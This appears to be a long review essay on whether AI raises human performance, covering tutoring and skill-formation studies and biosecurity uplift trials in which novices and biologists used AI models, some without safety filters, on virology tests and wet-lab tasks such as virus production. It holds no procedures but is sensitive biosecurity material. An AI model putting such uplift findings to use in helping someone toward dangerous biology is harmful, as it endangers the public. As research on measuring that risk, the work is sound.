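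*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a trial in which mostly experienced video-game players worked with an AI partner. They averaged 114 points when the AI explained what it was doing and 125 when it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial had no novice comparison group.

More detail isn't always better for learners either. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, although concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds. More confused students may have received longer replies, so this doesn't show that length reduced understanding.

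### Errors that users cannot see

Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so they could also test whether explanations help people spot errors. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer, and both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces "persuasive but not informative", which seems too harsh because the reasoning led people to accept more of the right answers, though it didn't help them reject wrong ones. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted to 47%.

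People were also poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 58 non-experts on two security tasks. Thirty-four sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones. The other 24, who studied or researched cybersecurity but had never done intrusion detection, looked for attacks in network traffic records. Everyone did half the items alone and half with a chatbot. Performance was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by missed threats and false alarms. With the chatbot, F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.84 on phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 on intrusions.

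The larger gain on the less familiar task fits the idea that people gain most on tasks they know least about, but the two tasks used different models and different kinds of participants. On the intrusion task, everyone also worked alone first, so some of that gain could come from practice.

Participants corrected a mistake by following the chatbot in 14 cases on each task. They dropped a correct verdict for the chatbot's wrong one in 3 cases on phishing, the easier task, and 5 on intrusions, the harder one. So about a sixth of these changes on phishing and a quarter on intrusions were for the worse, although there are too few cases to conclude that the tasks differ. On phishing, the odds that people followed the advice were nearly five times as high when it was worded confidently.

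Skill does not reliably protect against such errors, although the rival hypothesis is that experts would catch them. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which elite consultants who trusted AI on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

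### What people can do once the AI is gone

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's work while they have access to it but leave their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results vary a lot with how people interact with the AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports one of the clearer tests. According to Anthropic's published account, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two short programs with a code library they didn't know. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster,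 a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can hold back lasting skill development, but it doesn't show the expected gain in performance while using AI.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Groups that asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it averaged between 65% and 86%, while those that left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40%. The groups were small, with two to seven members each. People also chose their own approach, so the abler engineers may have been the ones who asked for explanations, a doubt that also applied to the early studies of self-explanation. The largest group, seven people who asked only conceptual questions, averaged 65%, about the same as engineers without AI. Explanations may have preserved this group's learning, but there is no sign that they improved it.

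Two other studies point the same way, though neither shows cause and effect. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once the help was removed, but they may have been the ones who were already struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers and finds slower growth in skill among those whose records suggest that AI was replacing practice. This pattern did not hold for programmers on elite competition rosters.

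Tariq and colleagues are more optimistic. Some participants in their phishing study used the chatbot for three emails and then judged three more alone, and their scores kept improving. But no group judged all six emails without AI, so ordinary practice could explain the improvement. The evidence from customer support is a little stronger, since *Generative AI at Work* also reports signs that the assistant helped workers learn.

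*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, gives the best case for lasting benefits. It compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem than those who had worked with human tutors. But a human tutor reviewed every message the model drafted, so these pupils, like students given worked examples, were learning from checked explanations. People who use a chatbot alone don't have that check.

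## Novices answering biology questions with AI: the Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The classroom research predicts that novices gain most when the knowledge a task needs can be written down. Zhang and colleagues tested novices under conditions that fit this prediction. The problems were difficult but could be solved entirely on a computer, and the novices had hours to work on them with several of the best AI models of mid-2025. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wrote several of the test sets.

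### Two groups of novices and eight sets of tasks

The 57 participants formed two groups that did different work. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, and most did a single long coding task. Some participants had tested AI models or written prompts for them. One control participant's notes mention past laboratory work, so not everyone was a complete beginner.

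The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with AI or with the internet only. The other ten people alternated between the two from task to task. Alternating compares people with themselves, so differences in ability don't affect the result. But what someone learned from the AI on one question could help them answer the next one without it, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller. Alternating also meant that most of the answers came from just ten people.

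The AI group could use as many models as they liked. They sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
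|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Finding out why virology experiments fail | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Interpreting papers, figures and DNA sequences | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
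| World Class Biology | Specialist research knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding for DNA design and laboratory automation | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Typically, two people answered each of the shorter questions and about 15 did each coding task. On the three "Capabilities" tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at random would get about one in 16 four-statement questions right and one in 1,024 ten-statement questions.

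### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with AI. Novices with AI were therefore roughly three and a half times as likely to be right, giving about 12 more correct answers per 100.

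For a trial like this one, a typical logistic regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × AI + person + question

where p is the chance of a correct answer and AI is 1 for someone with access and 0 for someone without. The last two terms allow for the fact that some people are abler and some questions easier. Fitting the model to all the answers gives an estimate of b, and raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a b of about 1.43.

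The novices' 5% success rate without AI is equivalent to odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which convert back to a success rate of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%, close to the reported figure. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 12% and 27%, so even at the low end, AI more than doubled the novices' success rate.

### Where AI helped and where it didn't

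The AI group did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows three of the larger gains and the one exception.

| Tasks | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| DNA-design task in ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
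| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The DNA-design result is the most striking, but it comes from about 15 people. If the task was marked pass or fail, the two scores would match seven successes out of nine with AI and one out of six without. AI also helped a lot with programming a laboratory robot. On the third ABC-Bench task, which has no published method to follow, everyone in both groups scored zero. This floor effect means the result can't show whether AI gave partial help.

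On Long-Form Virology, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the task became interpreting one document rather than searching the literature. One control participant wrote that AI seemed less necessary here than on other tasks because there was less information to find. If that explanation is right, much of the AI's value on other tasks came from finding and combining information, and a good document can provide much of the same help. The result is also somewhat harder to interpret because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part and had to mark participants on seven criteria instead of ten.

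Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, says in its summary of the trial that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That is true of the five-hour DNA-design task, but the longest task, at 13 hours, showed no gain.

### The comparison with experts

Experts answered some of the same questions as a baseline, using any resources except AI and colleagues. Novices with AI outscored them on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. On molecular biology, the novices scored lower than the experts, 25.3% to 32.5%.

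None of these three differences is clear on its own. If the AI group gave about one answer to each question, its virology score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and its scores on the other two tests have wider margins. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. But time alone did little for novices. Without AI, they scored only about a quarter as much as the experts on virology and a third as much on human pathogens, and AI was enough to close both gaps.

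In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave biologists who could program the same limit of five hours per coding task as the novices, but no AI. The biologists had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, and nine to 13 of them did each task. They averaged 33% on DNA design, far below the novices with AI, and 22% on the task with no published method, where the novices scored zero with or without AI. With so few people this is only suggestive, but expertise seems to have mattered most where there was no established method for novices to get from a model.

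No experts in the trial had AI, so it doesn't show whether they gain more or less from it than novices. To match the novices' gain in percentage points, experts with AI would have needed to score about 45% on the virology test and 62% on human pathogens. Models working alone averaged 41% on human pathogens, so I would guess that novices gained more there than experts would have. But an expert and a model may know different things and do better together than either does alone. The only direct evidence comes from other trials, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave AI to trained biologists.

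### Why models often did better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI. It scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2% for the novices. On molecular biology it scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%, so they would have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. For these short questions, the researchers just gave each model the question and took its answer.

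Participants didn't know which model was best, so the average model is arguably a fairer comparison. On human pathogens, novices using the models scored 41.3%, about the same as the 41.1% the models averaged on their own.

Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. That may be true, but I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because a score of 27.8% could come from just five right answers out of 18, and a few participants had found questions from this set posted online.

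Zhang and colleagues conclude that people didn't get as much out of the models as they could have and often trusted them too little. About 83% of AI users tried to check the models' answers, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. These percentages fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the trial, so some people were probably counted more than once. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

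One participant's notes on a molecular biology question show how a novice might get a question wrong even when the model gives a good answer. The participant asked a model to explain a procedure, then checked which of the answer choices it included. The novice therefore had to do the matching, and a single wrong match on this test makes the whole answer wrong.

The scores fit two explanations. Novices may have asked worse questions than the researchers did and received worse answers, or they may have received right answers and rejected them. Better prompting would solve only the first problem. Deferring to the model more often would help with the second, but only where the model is usually right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw, and more deference would have raised that share.

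### Explanations, confidence and time

When the researchers asked what help had been most useful, 35% of responses named explanations of concepts, 25% finding information and only 12% spotting errors. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suspect that correcting errors raised scores more than explanation. With AI access, the share of responses in which participants fixed a major mistake rose by an estimated 37 percentage points, but how often they explained their own reasoning did not change significantly.

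This is weak evidence against the value of explanations. The confidence interval for the 37 points runs from about 6 to 67, AI models sorted the participants' notes, and the analysis doesn't show that the corrections led to right answers.

Participants with AI wrote answers that were about 38 words longer, slightly less clear and more likely to contain step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that many answers contained text generated by the models. One participant admitted to finding answers more than learning the principles behind them, as we would expect from the research on passive reading.

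Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. The AI group was more confident throughout. At 100% confidence, participants with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups, though somewhat better with AI. People with AI gave ratings above 90 much more often, so they probably made more confident mistakes in total.

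On the three "Capabilities" tests, the AI group was closer to the right answer at every check. Its scores kept rising on several task sets, including human pathogens and DNA design, while the control group's scores barely changed. Participants could stop once they had made no real progress since the last check, so the control group's scores may have stayed flat partly because people gave up.

### How far the results carry over

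Participants knew whether they had AI, and those in the control group may have tried less hard because they expected to do badly. Most of those answering the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, though it also did little to encourage persistence. Someone with a strong motive might get more out of both the models and the internet.

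Another problem is that the questions in LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam are public, so the models may have seen them in training. After some participants found questions online, the researchers stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked people working on LAB-Bench not to look at the answers.

The trial was also done entirely on computers. A written question about a failed experiment supplies the relevant facts, but someone in a laboratory has to notice them and then fix the problem by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares this trial with the 153-person laboratory trial, where AI made little difference to how many novices finished the work. It concludes that the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That seems right, although two trials with different tasks and participants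 can't show how much faster.

Most participants reported little difficulty with the models' safeguards, or at least didn't mention any.

Newer models have overtaken those in the trial. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. The Virology Capabilities Test is an exception, but models have improved quickly on it too. SecureBio (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on that test in April 2026, and 64.7% on human pathogens. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) showed GPT-5.5's successor scoring about 54% on virology and 60% on molecular biology, above every expert who had taken the tests. On the coding tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the best 2026 models got perfect scores on DNA design and the laboratory robot, but did worst on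 the task with no published method.

A novice who copied GPT-5.6 Sol's virology answers would score roughly twice as high as the trial's AI group. Real users would probably gain less, since the trial's novices often scored lower than the models they had access to.

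## Novices doing laboratory work with AI: the Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the 153-person trial, the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the main laboratory tasks, although it had more than tripled novices' accuracy in the computer-based tests run by Zhang and colleagues.

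### Eight weeks of unsupervised work

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, on which the population average is 100.

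Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could watch videos, search the literature and read discussion forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

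The trial had five types of task: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task but had to work out a procedure and pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

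The trial left out some obstacles that a real project would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### Results on each task

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
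| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

Each P value is the chance of seeing an AI advantage at least as large as the observed one if AI made no difference. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

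The AI group's lead in virus production partly reflects its lead in cell culture, because participants had to culture cells successfully before they could attempt the virus. Among those who did, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group produced the virus.

Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the cell-culture difference was statistically significant. It was not significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The analysis plan made the comparison of all participants the primary one, so "not significant" is the better answer. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance".

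Even the result for regular attenders is borderline. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for AI, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. A two-sided test would double the P value to about 0.05.

The improvement is probably real, though, because AI users also succeeded sooner. Half of them had finished the task by day 31, while half of the internet group had finished by day 45. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with AI and four without it. These figures come from the same people as the success rates, so they are not independent confirmation, but they make a fluke less likely.

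### Earlier starts and further progress

Many participants made progress on tasks they never finished. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and compared the share of each group that completed each one. The AI group's share was larger at every step except the final step of DNA assembly. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22. The AI group's lead across so many steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few more people starting a task can put one group ahead at every step.

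AI seems to have helped people start. In the DNA task, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, which fits the prediction that gains are largest at the start of a task. But they were no quicker to request the right materials, so their earlier plans were not necessarily better.

AI did not make the work feel easier. Both groups gave similar ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration, early in the trial and at the end. Based on cognitive load theory, we would expect less strain in the AI group. That group may have used any spare mental capacity to attempt more.

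After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model includes a skill level for each participant and treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the estimate for each task also draws on data from the others. They estimated that success on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as likely with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range, and about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

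For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse. The estimate is above 1 because the model borrows information from the other tasks. Borrowing is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in roughly the same way. But if the AI models gave good advice about cells and bad advice about DNA, an average over both is a poor guide to either.

The researchers also checked whether AI helped some novices more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other main tasks. People with less biology experience seemed to gain more, as the classroom research predicts. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the odds ratio for AI shrank by about a third, but the confidence interval runs from a two-thirds reduction to a one-third increase. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so the comparison covers only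 a narrow range of experience.

### What nine completions can show

There were only nine completions in total, so a different outcome for one or two people could have reversed the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. In absolute terms, the completion rate with AI could have been anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher.

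This is enough to rule out the effect the researchers designed the trial to find. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. The low completion rates left the trial with much less power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, though an effect of that size would matter to anyone worried about misuse. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

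Five people completed all the core tasks without AI, which suggests that a small minority of novices can do so within eight weeks, given a stocked laboratory and the internet. According to METR, people had previously disagreed a lot about how much novices could do unaided.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at DNA assembly were unrelated to success at virus production, we would expect about two people in each group to succeed at both. Five did in one group and four in the other. General ability probably explains some of this. Scoring one standard deviation higher on non-verbal reasoning nearly doubled the odds of success at cell culture, about as much as access to AI did.

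### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was a completion rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

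The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The virologists expected a smaller gain from AI than the median forecaster did, so their main mistake was overestimating what novices could do without it. People who have practised a technique for years may forget how hard it was to learn, although with only 17 virologists the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Even the superforecasters' predicted gain of 8 points is just outside the trial's confidence interval.

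The result changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk, but not by much. Sixty-five of the forecasters later re-estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

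### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

The result may be weak because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A written answer can describe healthy cells, but the user still has to recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text.

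Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped. Some of this decline may come from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images, or used the models more, did not clearly do better at cell culture.

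The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Cell culture was expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and AI had its largest apparent effect on this task. AI gave no advantage in DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing materials on a computer before the bench work begins. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, we would expect AI to help more with DNA assembly than with cell culture.

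In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision and within weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a procedure reliably or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think only this last skill is a serious barrier, and that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even school pupils learn basic laboratory work.

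The trial partly supports this. Half of the participants could measure liquids accurately within about three days without a teacher. But students normally learn from people who correct their mistakes, so the number of graduates is weak evidence of what someone can learn alone. Most participants could do one or two things well and still failed the sequence. Jia and colleagues are probably right that no single manual skill keeps novices out, but the trial gives more reason to doubt that novices can combine several skills without supervision.

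Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Active Site's results suggest that access to a mid-2025 model wasn't enough to make an ordinary novice competent. They don't refute Brent and McKelvey's claim, though, because a determined person with more time might do better than a paid volunteer.

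### How often the plan was wrong

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, followed this up in November 2026 with *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one part of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Participants could do this entirely on a computer, so a lack of manual skill couldn't explain a wrong choice.

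This step looked easy in the original analysis, which counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most of the failures happened at the bench. But many of those 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked participants' notebooks to see which pieces they had used in their last attempt.

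| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. By the original count, the success rate in the laboratory was 21% (12 of 56).

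If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with bad plans might have failed anyway for other reasons.

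The recount is strong evidence that planning was a major obstacle, but weaker evidence that the models caused the bad choices. A participant can choose badly because the model was wrong, because the question left out necessary information, or because they misread a good answer. The 27 wrong choices of DNA therefore don't measure how often the models were wrong. They also don't show that AI made people's choices worse, which would require the same recount for the internet group. Under the original, more generous coding, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

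It may not matter much for comparing novices with experts whether the model was wrong or the question was poor. Both problems would fit the argument that experts gain more because they ask better questions and catch errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than newer models do.

### Did the novices notice?

Many apparently did not notice the error, or noticed it too late. The 27 people who chose the wrong DNA were still using it in their last attempt before they gave up or ran out of time. They could send samples for sequencing and get the results within a day, so some must have known something was wrong. But a failed result doesn't show which step caused it, and a beginner could easily blame their own technique when the plan was at fault. The decline in AI users' confidence suggests they had become more sceptical in general, which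 is less useful than knowing which advice to reject.

Experiments outside the laboratory suggest how people come to accept bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but with AI available they almost stopped doing so. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more careful, but they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. The experiments were deliberately a worst case, and laboratory workers, unlike people taking a quiz, get a warning when an experiment fails.

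Some mistakes are easy for a novice to catch. In a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, an early version of the set-up used a chatbot that could handle video and speech. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Anyone using the equipment can see that this is wrong, but they can't see that a tube contains the wrong piece of DNA, because it looks like any other clear liquid.

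*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues) reports a trial in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it succeeded. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the internet group, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study provides little evidence of what novices can do alone.

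The trial's most useful finding about step-by-step explanations is that users said o1's answers were often too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down. The classroom research would lead us to expect this complaint from experts, but these users were beginners. A beginner at the bench may need only the next step and a way to tell whether it worked, with the reasons available on request.

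### Would newer models change the result?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that a trial with these models could find more uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task, where many people began with an unworkable plan. Better advice would do less for people who had a good plan and still failed at the lab work, and it only helps novices who ask the right question and follow the answer.

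Even the newest models are unreliable at harder versions of the same work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete DNA-assembly experiment, which is harder than choosing from a small supplied set. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It passed 27% of the tasks that required a full procedure, and even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of 50 unsolved. The model rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its designs often fell just short because it skipped checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely.

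That kind of failure favours experts. Someone who makes those checks routinely can repair a design that is nearly right, while a novice would probably use it in the lab unchanged. Asking a model several times also favours experts, because it raises the chance of getting a good answer but only helps a user who can recognise it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on changing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, found a related weakness. Models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental results, but worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best.

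Only another trial can show the net effect of these improvements and remaining faults on people doing laboratory work. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still describing laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial and could extend the method to more experienced people, such as PhD students. Such trials are slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

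The forecasters expect progress to be gradual. After they saw the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the transcript analysis showed how many participants had started with a plan that couldn't work, so 7% now looks somewhat low.

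## Trained biologists with AI: the OpenAI and Anthropic trials

Unlike Zhang and colleagues and Active Site, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have given AI to trained biologists. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with students and with biologists who had doctorates, and Anthropic has since given several of its models to doctoral-level biologists. In all these trials, participants wrote plans and procedures, but nobody carried them out.

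### Students and PhD biologists with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people. Fifty had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

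All participants answered the same five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions so that the answers could not be combined into one process. A virologist scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the person had used AI. The accuracy score measured whether the answer included the key steps, and the completeness score measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. OpenAI calls these details "tacit information", although the tacit knowledge that matters in laboratory work is the kind people cannot write down.

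| | PhD biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse dangerous questions | Standard version |
| Conversations containing a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |
| Gain in accuracy with AI | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness with AI | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

The biologists gained 0.63 points more than the students on accuracy and 0.41 more on completeness. At face value, this supports the rival hypothesis that experts benefit more from AI.

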